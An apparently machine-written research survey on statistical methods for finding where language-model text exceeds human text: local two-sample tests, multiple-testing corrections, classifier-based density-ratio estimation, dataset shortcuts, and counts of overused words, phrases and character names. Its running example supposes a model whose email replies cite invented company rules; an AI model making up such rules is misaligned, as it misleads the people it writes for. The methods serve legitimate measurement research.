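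It is hard to say exactly which region such a test has flagged. Almost every long text occurs only once, so each point has a single label, model or human, which is not enough to show a difference there. The regression must therefore also use labels from similar texts. In *Local Two-Sample Testing over Graphs and Point-Clouds by Random-Walk Distributions*, Landa, Qu and colleagues (2021) object that the size of the region these texts come from is unknown, because it depends on the regression method and on the unknown distributions. With a finite sample, a significant result at a point therefore does not guarantee that the distributions differ at that point.

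Their alternative defines the neighbourhoods before using the labels. They connect similar items in a graph and start a random walk from each item. The items the walk is likely to reach in a few steps form a small neighbourhood, and longer walks give larger ones. They then use the labels to test whether the weighted share of one class in a neighbourhood is higher than chance would explain. A rejection guarantees, up to the chosen error rate, that the first distribution exceeds the second for at least one item in the neighbourhood. It does not identify the item, so if a neighbourhood mixed invented company rules with ordinary acceptances, the test would not show which of them the model overproduces.

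Awaya, Xu and Ma (2025) argue in *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios* that testing for equality is often the wrong goal. In many applications the distributions are already known to differ, and a test with a large enough sample will always reject equality. They instead estimate the ratio of the two densities, using a combination of many small decision trees. The trees minimise a loss that is lowest when their output is the square root of the true ratio. A Bayesian version produces a range of plausible ratios at each point instead of one number. This is the only one of the three local methods that directly addresses the size of the difference. But where the human sample contains nothing, the data don't limit how high the ratio might be, so the upper end of the range depends on the prior assumptions.

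The three methods have so far proved useful on data about galaxies, contaminated wells, cells and microbes. To apply them to text, someone must first choose features or an embedding, and the methods can miss differences that this choice doesn't capture.

### The cost of testing many regions

Local tests involve many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. At a significance level of 0.05, testing 500 regions of two identical distributions produces about 25 false alarms. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.0001 for 500 regions.

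This correction can make a test miss a real excess. With 1,000 replies from each side, E appears about ten times in the model's sample and usually not at all in the human one. If both sides produced E at the same rate, each of the ten would be equally likely to come from either side, and the chance that all ten came from the model would be 1 in 1,024, or about 0.001. That is strong evidence if E is the only region tested. With 500 regions, it is about ten times too large to pass the corrected threshold, even though the true ratio is 101.

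There are several ways to recover it:

- **A larger sample.** Fourteen occurrences against none would pass, since the chance is then 1 in 16,384. With 2,000 replies from each side, about 20 are expected. The number required grows slowly with the number of tests: for half a million regions, 24 against none would be enough.
- **A more lenient correction.** Freeman and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged regions to 5%, instead of the chance of any false alarm at all. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k times the Bonferroni threshold. E would pass if at least nine other regions had p-values as small as its own, which is plausible when a model differs from people in many ways.
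- **Splitting the data.** Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021), in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, learn a witness function on one half of the data and test it on the other half. In the same spirit, a researcher could look for suspicious kinds of reply in the first half and test only those in the second. There E would appear about five times against none, a chance of 1 in 32, which passes at 0.05 only if E is the sole candidate.

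Splitting also guards against a less visible form of multiple testing. If a researcher notices the invented rules while reading the sample and then tests that category on the same sample, they have in effect tested every category they might have noticed.

Model text is easy to generate, so one can also enlarge only the model's sample. Among 100,000 model replies, about 1,010 would be of kind E. If people sent such replies equally often, the chance of finding none in 1,000 human replies would be about 0.00004, which passes even the Bonferroni threshold. But the number of human texts still limits what the test can detect. If the model produces a kind of text with probability q, and people do so equally often, the chance that n human texts contain none of it is (1 − q)^n. With 1,000 human texts, that chance falls below 0.0001 only if q is at least about 0.9%. A kind of text that the model produces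 less often cannot pass the test, however high its ratio and however much model text one collects.

### Why neither verdict settles the ratio

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data behind it. With 1,000 replies from each side, the excess of acceptances, with a ratio of 1.17, has a one-sided p-value of about 1 in 700,000. For the excess of invented rules, with a ratio of 101, the corresponding p-value is 1 in 1,024. The evidence is far stronger for the acceptances, so ranking regions by significance would put invented rules second even though their ratio is more extreme.

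Even when the test rejects for E itself, the data give only a rough lower bound on its ratio. If the true ratio were 2.9, all ten occurrences would still come from the model about 5% of the time, so the data are hard to reconcile with ratios much below 2.9 but are compatible with any higher ratio.

MMD estimates a distance, which is more informative than a p-value. Gao and colleagues found that one company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights (0.03) as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But this distance does not track the largest ratio either. With the exact-match kernel, MMD² stays at 0.0162 even when E's ratio is about 100 billion, as in the earlier variant of the example.

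Failing to reject is even weaker evidence, because the test may simply have had little power. Gretton and colleagues stress that even a test that would find any difference with unlimited data offers no guarantee at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the distributions. *Two-Sample Testing with a Graph-Based Total Variation Integral Probability Metric* (2024) shows that a difference confined to a small region becomes harder to detect as the region shrinks. Suppose a model invents a company rule once in 10,000 replies and people do so once in ten million, a ratio of 1,000. About nine times in ten, samples of 1,000 replies from each side will contain no such reply, and no statistic computed from them could reveal the excess.

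## Can a classifier measure how large the excess is?

Local tests use a classifier's output only as evidence of a difference, and their statistic barely changes once the ratio is large. Researchers can also convert the same output into an estimate of the ratio, which is called density-ratio estimation. This works well where P and Q are similar. Where the ratio is extreme, a tiny error in the output can change the estimate tenfold, and there is rarely enough human text to correct the error.

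### From a score to a ratio

A discriminator is a classifier trained to tell model text from human text. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of each, and let d be the probability it assigns to a text having come from the model. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, derive the ratio from Bayes' rule. With equal samples, the odds are even before anyone looks at the text. An ideal discriminator that looks at text x then gives

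d = ½Q(x) / [½Q(x) + ½P(x)] = Q(x) / [Q(x) + P(x)]

The probability that a person wrote it is 1 − d, or P(x) / [Q(x) + P(x)]. Dividing one by the other gives

d / (1 − d) = Q(x) / P(x) = r

For an acceptance in the email example, d is 0.54 and the ratio is 1.17. If the samples are unequal, the ratio is d/(1 − d) multiplied by the number of human texts and divided by the number of model texts. With 100,000 model replies and 1,000 human ones, a text with a ratio of exactly 1 gets a d of 0.99, and skipping this correction would put its ratio at about 100.

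Ordinary training pushes d towards the ideal value. The usual logistic loss is −ln d for each model text and −ln(1 − d) for each human text. For a kind of text with probabilities Q and P, the average loss is proportional to −Q ln d − P ln(1 − d), which is lowest when d has its ideal value, where d/(1 − d) = Q/P. A flexible enough classifier with unlimited data would therefore recover the exact ratio without modelling P or Q separately.

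### Why high scores are fragile

The ratio d/(1 − d) changes slowly when d is near 0.5 and very quickly when d is near 1. Raising d from 0.5 to 0.509 changes the ratio from 1 to 1.04, while the same increase from 0.99 changes it from 99 to 999.

Training does little to prevent such errors. For replies that cite an invented company rule (E), the correct d is 0.990. A discriminator that outputs 0.999 instead implies a ratio of 999, but the true ratio is 101. Its accuracy doesn't change, because both values are above 0.5, and its average loss of 0.68 rises by only 0.00007.

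With 1,000 replies from people and 1,000 from the model, the estimated ratio for E cannot be close to the true one. The human sample usually contains no reply in E, so a discriminator that can pick out E gets the lowest loss by outputting 1, which implies an infinite ratio. If the human sample contains one, the estimate drops to about 10, because the model sample contains about ten.

The choice of loss also affects which ratios are estimated accurately. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (Zellinger, 2024) shows that the logistic loss and other common choices favour accuracy on small ratios over large ones. For the logistic loss, the penalty for a small error in the ratio r is proportional to 1/[r(1 + r)], so the same error is penalised about 5,000 times less at a ratio of 101 than at a ratio of 1. Zellinger constructs losses that instead favour accuracy on large ratios. Across 484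 tasks involving text, images and sensor signals, these losses worked better on average than earlier ones for choosing the settings of systems that had to adapt to new data. But a different loss only changes how much each text in the sample counts, so it cannot supply the missing human examples of E.

### Calibrating the score

A discriminator is calibrated if 99% of the texts it scores 0.99 come from the model, and likewise for every other score. Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015), in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, developed a method for particle physics that does not assume the raw scores are calibrated. They train the classifier, run it on fresh examples from both sources, and estimate the ratio at each score by dividing how often one source produces that score by how often the other does.

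They prove that this gives the exact ratio as long as the score always rises (or always falls) with the true ratio, even if the scores are wrong. For example, a badly calibrated discriminator might give every E reply a score of 0.7. If fresh model replies receive that score 101 times as often as fresh human replies do, the estimate is still 101.

Cranmer and colleagues note that when a classifier does not track the ratio, calibration makes its conclusions valid but weaker. The estimate then applies to the whole group of texts that share a score. A classifier that cannot tell E from replies that ask for a reason (C) would therefore hide the excess of E, as counting the two as one kind did.

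Calibration also needs a lot of human text at the scores where human text is scarce. Among 1,000 new texts with the same high score, about ten would be human if the true probability that a text is model-written were 0.99, and about one if it were 0.999. Collecting 1,000 replies of kind E takes about 100,000 replies each from people and the model. Physicists can rerun their simulator to get more examples, but no such simulator exists for human writing.

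### The density-chasm problem

These difficulties grow as P and Q move apart. Suppose the true ratio on the model's texts is a million, so the correct d is 0.999999, and a discriminator outputs 0.9999. It still classifies almost every text correctly, and its loss on those texts is only about 0.0001 above the ideal. But the ratio it implies is 10,000, a hundred times too low. Many other wrong ratios would give nearly the same accuracy and loss.

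Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann named this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020). In their experiments it appeared whenever the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. Long texts can easily reach that level because differences add up from token to token. Jumelet and Zuidema's small model differed from its artificial grammar by about 0.05 nats per token, and at that rate a 400-token text would reach 20 nats.

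Their simplest demonstration uses two bell curves with the same centre, one a million times narrower than the other. The classifier has the correct mathematical form and only one unknown parameter, and a grid search finds its best value, so the limited sample is the only source of error. With 10,000 draws from each curve, the estimate was still far from the true value. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

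The cause is a gap in the data. Of 10,000 draws from the broad curve, even the one nearest the centre typically lies about a hundred times further out than the narrow curve's draws. With no samples in between, the data don't determine how quickly the ratio falls. The KL divergence, averaged over the narrow curve, is only about 13 nats here, which suggests that 20 nats is a rule of thumb and not a safe limit.

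Choi and colleagues work through a similar case with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred at m and −m. The true ratio at a point x is e^(2mx), so a logistic classifier should learn a slope of 2m. But if every draw from the first curve is positive and every draw from the second is negative, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so the fitted slope grows without limit. It stays finite only if some draws land on the wrong side of zero. This happens about once in 740 draws when m is 3, once in 32,000 when m is 4 and once in 3.5 million when m is 5. The required sample size grows exponentially with m², and so with the KL divergence.

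Methods that fit the ratio without a classifier can fail in the same way. In *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators*, Banzato, Drton and colleagues (2025) study KLIEP, a standard method that describes each item by a list of features. They prove that KLIEP has no solution if the average features of the numerator sample lie outside the range spanned by the other sample. In one example, the other sample has the values −1, 0, 1 and 2. KLIEP works if the numerator sample averages 1 and fails if it averages 2 or 3.

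For the emails, one feature might be whether a reply cites an invented rule. If this feature is 0 for every human reply in the sample but averages about 0.01 for the model's replies, no estimate exists. A large enough penalty on extreme estimates restores a solution, but the size of the estimated ratio then depends on the penalty.

### Bridging the gap

Rhodes and colleagues replace one easy classification with several hard ones. They build a chain of intermediate datasets that change gradually from one sample into the other, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiply the resulting ratios. For example, a ratio of a million might become the product of six ratios of 10. A ratio of 10 corresponds to a d of 0.909, where an error of 0.009 changes the ratio by 12%. Even if all six classifiers were wrong by that much in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of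 two.

On the first pair of bell curves, this telescoping method did better with 100 draws than a single classifier did with 100,000, but both methods started with the correct form of the ratio and the true value of one of its two coefficients. In a harder test, telescoping accurately estimated a KL divergence of 80 nats between two bell curves in 320 dimensions, while single classifiers became severely inaccurate above 20 nats.

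For discrete data such as text, the intermediate items are splices that take some parts from one sample and the rest from the other. An item halfway between a model's email and a person's would be half of one followed by half of the other, and a classifier could probably spot the join. Rhodes and colleagues describe language as a promising application but did not test it.

Telescoping has another weakness, which Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge. Each classifier trains only on its own two neighbouring datasets, but all of them must score the same text to form the final product. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023), written by a team that includes all three inventors of telescoping, later found that the problem can be serious. The team joined two narrow,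 well-separated bell curves through three intermediate ones. All four classifiers were accurate on their own training distributions but inaccurate on draws from the two original curves, and their product was badly wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to distinguish P, Q and one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap both. The classifier gives each class a score, and the log ratio is the score for Q minus the score for P. Because the classifier sees every distribution during training, there is no mismatch with later use. In their tests, this often did much better than telescoping. But the proof that it recovers the true ratio assumes unlimited data and a fully flexible classifier. Applying the method to text would also require a source of writing that overlaps both people's and the model's.

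Some methods replace the chain of intermediate distributions with a continuous path. This usually requires compute-intensive numerical integration, but *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates the result in a single step. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) argues that methods with intermediate distributions still evaluate some of their components far from their training data. It proposes estimating only an average log ratio, which is easier because it is a single number. Such an average could reveal a large overall difference but would not locate E.

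Choi and colleagues train an invertible neural network on both samples together, so that it maps all the data into one compact cloud, and then train the classifier there. Because the mapping is invertible, each item keeps its original ratio. Srivastava and colleagues object that the mapping therefore cannot bring the two distributions any closer, and the method did not work well on their problems. Any benefit must come from giving the ratio a shape that is easier to fit. Text is harder to handle this way because these networks need continuous data. An ordinary embedding would make text continuous, but it is not invertible.

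None of these methods adds human text, so if the human sample contains no invented company rule, the estimate for E is extrapolated from other replies.

### What the guarantees assume about the ratio

Several papers from 2024 to 2026 prove how quickly an estimate approaches the true ratio as the samples grow. Every proof assumes a limit on how extreme the ratio can be.

*Bounds on L_p Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2024) assumes that the data lie in a bounded space and that the log ratio changes at a limited rate across it. Since the ratio cannot be above 1 everywhere, this also caps its maximum. Even so, halving the guaranteed error in a space with k dimensions takes 2^k times as much data, or about 10^30 times as much for 100 dimensions. Kitazawa also proves a lower limit on the root-mean-square error that grows exponentially with the KL divergence.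 In experiments with five-dimensional data, as the divergence rose from 1 to 14 nats, the average absolute error grew mildly, while measures that give more weight to large errors grew steeply.

A weaker assumption allows the ratio to be unbounded as long as very large values are rare enough. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, require the ratio, raised to some power greater than two, to have a finite average. They first estimate a relative ratio, which compares one distribution with a mixture of the two and so cannot exceed a known maximum. They then cap the estimate and convert it back to the ordinary ratio. With an even mixture, the relative ratio equals 2d, so the conversion follows the same steep curve as before.

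A finite average can still be enormous. If we average the cube of the ratio over human replies, E contributes about 100. In the earlier variant, where people send E once in ten trillion replies, it contributes about 10^20. The assumption still holds, but a guarantee with a constant that large is useless at any realistic sample size.

Liu and Guo (2026), in *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation*, study combinations of decision trees similar to those of Awaya and colleagues. They assume that the probability of extreme ratios falls off exponentially in both directions and that each training step makes enough progress. They cap the estimate at a level that rises only with the logarithm of the sample size. In their tests on public datasets, they capped the log ratio at 8, so no estimate of the ratio could exceed 2,981.

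Their guarantee also concerns an average error that weights each text by the square root of P times Q. A tenfold error on E would add only about 0.0007 to that average, so an estimator can meet the guarantee and still be badly wrong about invented rules.

*Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (Holzmann and Meister, 2026) gives a guarantee for a single point, which is closer to what someone worried about E would want. But it assumes that the ratio is bounded near that point and that the human density, which is the denominator, stays above a fixed minimum in a large enough share of the surrounding region. We do not know that minimum for rare texts. The guaranteed rate also depends on the smaller of the two samples, so once there is more model text than human text, generating more model text does not improve the rate.

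### What else a discriminator can learn

So far we have assumed that the two samples are fair draws from P and Q. In practice they also differ in how people collected and stored them, and a discriminator will use any difference that lowers its loss.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a clear case in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, from a public dataset of human and ChatGPT-3.5 text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. One feature alone ranked a random AI text above a random human one 82% of the time. It responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In the dataset, AI text was more likely to end in a full stop and human text in a space. An ordinary classifier trained on the same data also responded most strongly to punctuation.

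A trailing space probably reflects how someone prepared the file more than how people write, but it can distort every ratio. Suppose that 90% of the human emails end in a stray space, whatever their content, and none of the model's do. Acceptances without the space then make up 70% of all the model's replies but only 6% of all the human ones. Their ratio is 11.7 instead of 1.17, and the ratio for every other kind of reply without the space is also inflated tenfold.

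Testing on held-out data does not reveal the problem because, as *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) points out in a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, a random split puts the same shortcut into both halves. The paper recommends also testing on at least one other dataset and checking that accuracy holds up when length is kept constant. Checking calibration on held-out texts does not reveal the problem either. In the example above, it would confirm the ratio of 11.7, which is correct for those files but wrong for people.

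Length needs more care, because it can be a real difference between people and models as well as an artefact. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that the human texts its classifier mislabelled as AI averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it labelled correctly. The AI texts it mislabelled as human averaged 177 words, compared with 243 for those it labelled correctly. The paper's explanation, that short texts contain too little evidence, fits both results. A rule that long texts are human would fit only the first, because the mislabelled AI texts would then be the longer ones.

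Researchers can search for shortcuts directly. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies features that track length by comparing the longest and shortest tenth of human texts in each subject area and keeping those that differ strongly between the two groups in every area. Because people wrote all of these texts, the difference cannot come from whether a person or a model wrote them. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns from unlabeled training texts, each written as a small test that a program can run on any text. It then uses edited versions of the texts to check whether a pattern drives the classifier's decisions. Both approaches miss shortcuts that their features or proposed patterns don't cover.

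Matching the prompts removes one large source of error. If c is the prompt or topic and x the reply, the ratio that a discriminator estimates from pooled text is

[Q(c) / P(c)] × [Q(x|c) / P(x|c)]

where the first factor compares how often each topic occurs in the two samples. If the model's sample contains twice as many emails about meetings, every reply about meetings appears twice as overproduced as it is. Giving the model the same prompts that people answered, in the same proportions, makes the first factor 1. One human reply per prompt is enough for this, whereas Gao and colleagues' kernel test needs at least two. The discriminator must also see the prompt, or it will average over prompts and could miss a reply that is normal after one and bizarre after another.

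Matching does not remove differences in formatting or storage, so both samples should go through the same cleaning, including removing stray spaces. Cutting all texts to the same number of tokens removes length as a clue, but it also hides any excess that appears only near the end of long replies. Calibration requires texts whose prompts and writers did not appear in training. Otherwise, a discriminator that has memorised one person's style will look more reliable than it is on other people's writing.

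## Which words, phrases and names do models overuse?

A discriminator learns which features to use, and identifying them afterwards can take a lot of work. With counting, the researcher chooses a feature that anyone can check, such as the word "emphasize", and finds the share of model texts and of human texts that contain it. Dividing the model share by the human share estimates the ratio for the set of texts with that word, and subtracting the human share from the model share estimates the set's excess mass. Counting is the most direct way to locate an excess if the researcher thinks to count the right feature.

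### Counting words in matched continuations

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and cut each one near the middle. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote a new ending for each first half. Because the original endings and the model's follow the same openings, differences in topic can explain little of the difference in vocabulary.

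For each word w, Juzek counts the continuations that contain it within a window of 12 tokens. The fixed window keeps length from affecting the count, and repeats within it count once. If c(w) of N continuations contain the word, its smoothed share is

ℓ(w) = [c(w) + ½] / (N + 1)

and the log prevalence ratio compares the model's share with the human one:

LPR(w) = ln [ℓ_model(w) / ℓ_human(w)]

The added ½ is a smoothing constant, which avoids division by zero when no human continuation contains the word.

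Suppose a word appears in 200 of 100,000 model continuations and in none of the 100,000 human ones. Adding ½ to each count gives a ratio of 200.5/0.5 = 401. If one journalist had used the word once, the ratio would be 200.5/1.5, or about 134. With the original counts, adding 1 instead of ½ gives 201, and adding 0.1 gives 2,001. The ratio also depends on the sample size. With 200,000 continuations per side, 400 model uses and still no human ones, it would be 801, even though the model and the journalists had not changed.

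The largest ratios that researchers report therefore depend heavily on the constant. Some of Juzek's English counts show this:

| Word | Human count | Model count | Ratio, adding ½ | Ratio, adding 1 | Ratio, adding 10 | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| additionally | 0 | 421 | 843 | 422 | 43 | 0.42 |
| emphasize | 16 | 5,180 | 314 | 305 | 200 | 5.16 |
| revolutionize | 0 | 59 | 119 | 60 | 7 | 0.06 |
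| captivated | 1 | 94 | 63 | 48 | 9 | 0.09 |
| conservationist | 0 | 31 | 63 | 32 | 4 | 0.03 |

"Additionally" ranks first, but "emphasize" has twelve times as much excess mass and would overtake it with any constant above about 1.4. The ratio for "emphasize" is also more trustworthy because it is based on 16 human uses. To reduce noise, Juzek scores only words that appear in at least 20 model continuations, but a word that appears in exactly 20 and never in the human text still gets a ratio of 41.

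Corpus linguists have dealt with this problem for decades. *Simple maths for keywords* considers adding a constant of 1, 100 or 1,000 to every word's count per million; larger constants move common words up the list. *Measuring Keyness* notes that ratios favour very rare words, so researchers often combine them with a significance filter. CASS's *Log Ratio* points out that ranking by significance alone can put small but well-evidenced differences first.

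*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its smoothing depends on how common each phrase is in the whole corpus, and it ranks phrases by a z-score, which accounts for the uncertainty of each estimate. The top phrases for the model GLM-4-32B include "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply". But the paper compares the model's text with other models' text, so it would miss a phrase that every model overuses equally.

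Juzek's lists are similar across languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" are among the 200 most overused content words in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20, and adjectives meaning "innovative" in 18. The lists differ more between models. GPT-4.1-mini's English ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with Claude Haiku's but only 0.46 with Gemini's. When Juzek repeated the procedure with new random seeds, the correlation was 0.96.

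The sizes of the ratios are less certain than the ranking. Juzek generated the continuations at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, so a slight preference for a word can make the model choose it every time. Temperatures of 0.3 to 0.7 hardly changed the order of the 200 words the model used most (correlations of at least 0.976), but that does not show that "emphasize" would keep its ratio of 314 at those temperatures.

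Post-training seems to cause much of the overuse. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained version did, and used 813 of them more often than the human authors did. In a separate experiment, people chose between two versions of an abstract and preferred the one with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Even this slight preference could matter if training reinforces it over many comparisons.

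### Phrases and names in fiction

The most extreme ratios come from stories. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing with Gemma-3-12b and divided the frequency of each word and phrase by its frequency in human text. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent in the model's text. The ratio was 2,882 for "shimmered" and 1,192 for the three-word sequence "heart hammered ribs" (after removing common words such as "against"). The sentence pattern "It's not X, it's Y" was up to 6.3 times as frequent as in human writing. Readers probably notice this pattern more than its ratio suggests, because people already use it often enough that a sixfold increase adds many sentences.

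Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models from different developers, using five simple prompts such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

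The training data do not explain these rates in any simple way. One of the four models, OLMo 3, has public training data, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contain any of the 11 words. A model can therefore learn to greatly overuse words from text that was rare in its training data.

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) studied names in 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. Without special instructions, the average model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters. In French, "Leo" made up 16.6% of the generated names, about 24 times its 0.7% share of births in the civil registry. However, parents' choices of baby names are an imperfect stand-in for authors' choices of character names.

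Their main measure needs no human text. It is the probability that two characters, drawn at random from one model's stories, share a name:

Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where c_i is the number of characters with name i and N is the total number of named characters. This measures how concentrated Q is. It doesn't show how much of that concentration is excess, because human authors reuse names as well.

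When the team gave each model a list of its 20 favourite names and told it not to use them, the chance of a match fell from 7.3% to about 1.6%. Matches on those names nearly disappeared, but matches on other names rose about fivefold, from roughly 0.3% to 1.4%. Gemma, for instance, switched to "Hemlock". The share of English names that appear in a registry of real names also fell, from 52% to 20%. Counting only the banned names would have missed that some of the excess had moved to names that people use even less.

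### Well-known markers in everyday writing

Many of the words and phrases that readers associate with AI seem to be no more common in models' ordinary messages than in people's. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) gave 18 recent models 112 tasks involving emails, essays, social media posts and workplace chat. They compared how often 17 fixed expressions appeared in the 19,928 outputs and in human text written before ChatGPT. The median model used "delve", "tapestry", "as an AI", "do not hesitate" and "hope this email finds you" no more often than people did in any of the four kinds of writing.

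Only the em dash showed a large gap everywhere. People used it at most 0.041 times per 1,000 words, while the models' averages ranged from 1.5 to 16.5. The lowest rate for any model in any kind of writing was twelve times the highest human rate. Two of the four human collections, old Enron emails and tweets, contained no em dashes, so the ratio there is undefined. Roongta and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may reflect typing habits and the age of the texts.

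This result is compatible with the studies of overused words. "Delve" became notorious in scientific English, which SlopBench does not cover, and a median can hide a few models that use an expression heavily. Some tasks also forbid formal greetings, which would suppress phrases such as "hope this email finds you". But a list of markers from one genre and one generation of models cannot serve as a general test.

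SlopBench also found that every model had a more varied vocabulary than the matching human texts, measured by how quickly words start to repeat. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) found the opposite in two collections of eight million tokens each. The human collection contained 122,758 distinct words and the model collection 46,260. Distinct four-word phrases made up 89% of all four-word phrases in the human text and 69% in the model text. "One of the most" occurred 870 times in the human collection and 2,787 times in the model collection.

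The two studies used different texts, but their results could also both hold for the same model. Each of its emails might use a wide range of words, but nearly the same words as its other emails. Repetition across texts shows that the model favours a particular phrase, while repetition within a single text does not.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Counting words misses habits that nobody has listed or that have no fixed wording. Sparse autoencoders can find some of these. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each number tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts this list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs the original from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises non-zero entries, which pushes each entry, called a feature, to respond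 to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or a bold heading. Researchers can then count features in model and human text as they would count words.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) did this for academic peer reviews. They fine-tuned a small language model to detect AI text and trained sparse autoencoders on its internal activity. A second language model described each feature in words. They tested each description by having that model use it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other texts.

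Some features were extremely one-sided. A double colon after a bold heading appeared in 11 human reviews and 54,293 GPT-4o reviews, while "seem" or "seems", used to give an opinion, appeared in 59,993 human reviews and 1,133 model reviews. A feature for an opening square bracket in lists or strings appeared in 7 human reviews and 22,541 Llama reviews, which may reflect how someone stored the outputs more than how Llama writes. Dugan and colleagues suspect confounds, because every detector they trained on these reviews was almost perfect.

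*Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* describes broader habits, including wordy introductions, overconfident claims and repetition of the same idea. It also describes habits specific to one kind of text, such as excessive detail in writing about finance. A reader might be more likely to complain about these habits than about the number of colons, but they are harder to verify. When Dugan and colleagues informally checked some of their descriptions against simple search rules, about half matched almost perfectly. The rest tended to be too broad, so a feature labelled with a word may respond to only some uses of it.

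### Choosing the human baseline

The denominator of every ratio is a human frequency, which varies with the genre, age and origin of the text. Hamilton and Mimno's counts for "Elara" show how much the choice of human text matters. The name occurs 1,221 times per million words in their generated stories.

| Comparison text | "Elara" per million words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporary novels | 0.0 | above 24,000 |
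| Non-fiction from the web | 0.4 | about 3,000 |
| Fiction from the web | 1.2 | about 1,000 |
| Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data | 108 | 11 |

The first ratio is a lower limit, because a frequency printed as 0.0 could be anything below 0.05. The post-training data in the last comparison include conversations with ChatGPT, so that comparison is not with purely human writing. All four rows use the same model stories.

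Genre also affects the largest number in *Antislop*. For single words, Paech and colleagues used wordfreq, a database of word frequencies in many kinds of text, including news, Wikipedia and subtitles. A fantasy name will look overused in any story by that standard, whether a person or a model wrote it. For phrases, they used amateur fiction and older books, which is a fairer comparison. A high count with no baseline is even weaker evidence of overuse. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports that every model it studied uses "light" in more than 40% of its poems, but human poets also use the word often.

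*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on a rhetorical figure that models overuse, recommends a baseline matched for genre and purpose and written before generative models, since later text may contain model output. It cites an estimate that authors processed at least 13.5% of 2024 biomedical abstracts with a language model. Wordfreq's data stop at 2021, and 404 Media reported that its creator, Robyn Speer, has ended updates. *Why wordfreq will not be updated* gives AI pollution of the web as one reason.

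A little contamination has a large effect on high ratios. If a fraction s of the supposedly human text comes from the model, a true ratio of r appears as

r / (1 − s + s·r)

With 1% contamination, a ratio of 101 appears as about 50. With 13.5% it appears as 7, and no ratio, however extreme, can appear higher than 1/0.135, or 7.4. A ratio of 1.17 would still appear as 1.14. Contamination therefore hides the most extreme excesses while leaving mild ones almost intact. (People who edit with a model add less of its wording than this calculation assumes.)

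*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", also became abruptly more common in speech after its release, based on about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Where speakers have adopted a word, people's probability for it (P) has moved towards the model's (Q), so the ratio is correctly lower when measured against recent speech.

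Comparing new text with an old baseline can mistake unrelated changes in language for effects of AI. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) compared 37,760 papers on language processing from before and after ChatGPT. "Comprehensive" and "utilize" became more common, but so did "prompt", which reflects a new research topic. To separate the two causes, they had GPT-3.5 revise 3,000 passages from the earlier papers and checked which words also became more common in the revisions.

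### From an overused word to a whole text

Even with a perfect baseline, a word's high ratio does not apply equally to every text that contains it. Many studies count uses per million words, so a model can reach a high rate by repeating a word in a few texts. Hamilton and Mimno's stories contain "Mara" more than twice as often as "Elias" (5,200 uses per million words against 2,428), but fewer of them include a Mara (16.7% against 26.5%). A topic can also raise a word's rate this way. Juzek and Ward's list of words that post-training made more common includes "radar", which they doubt is related to raters' preferences.

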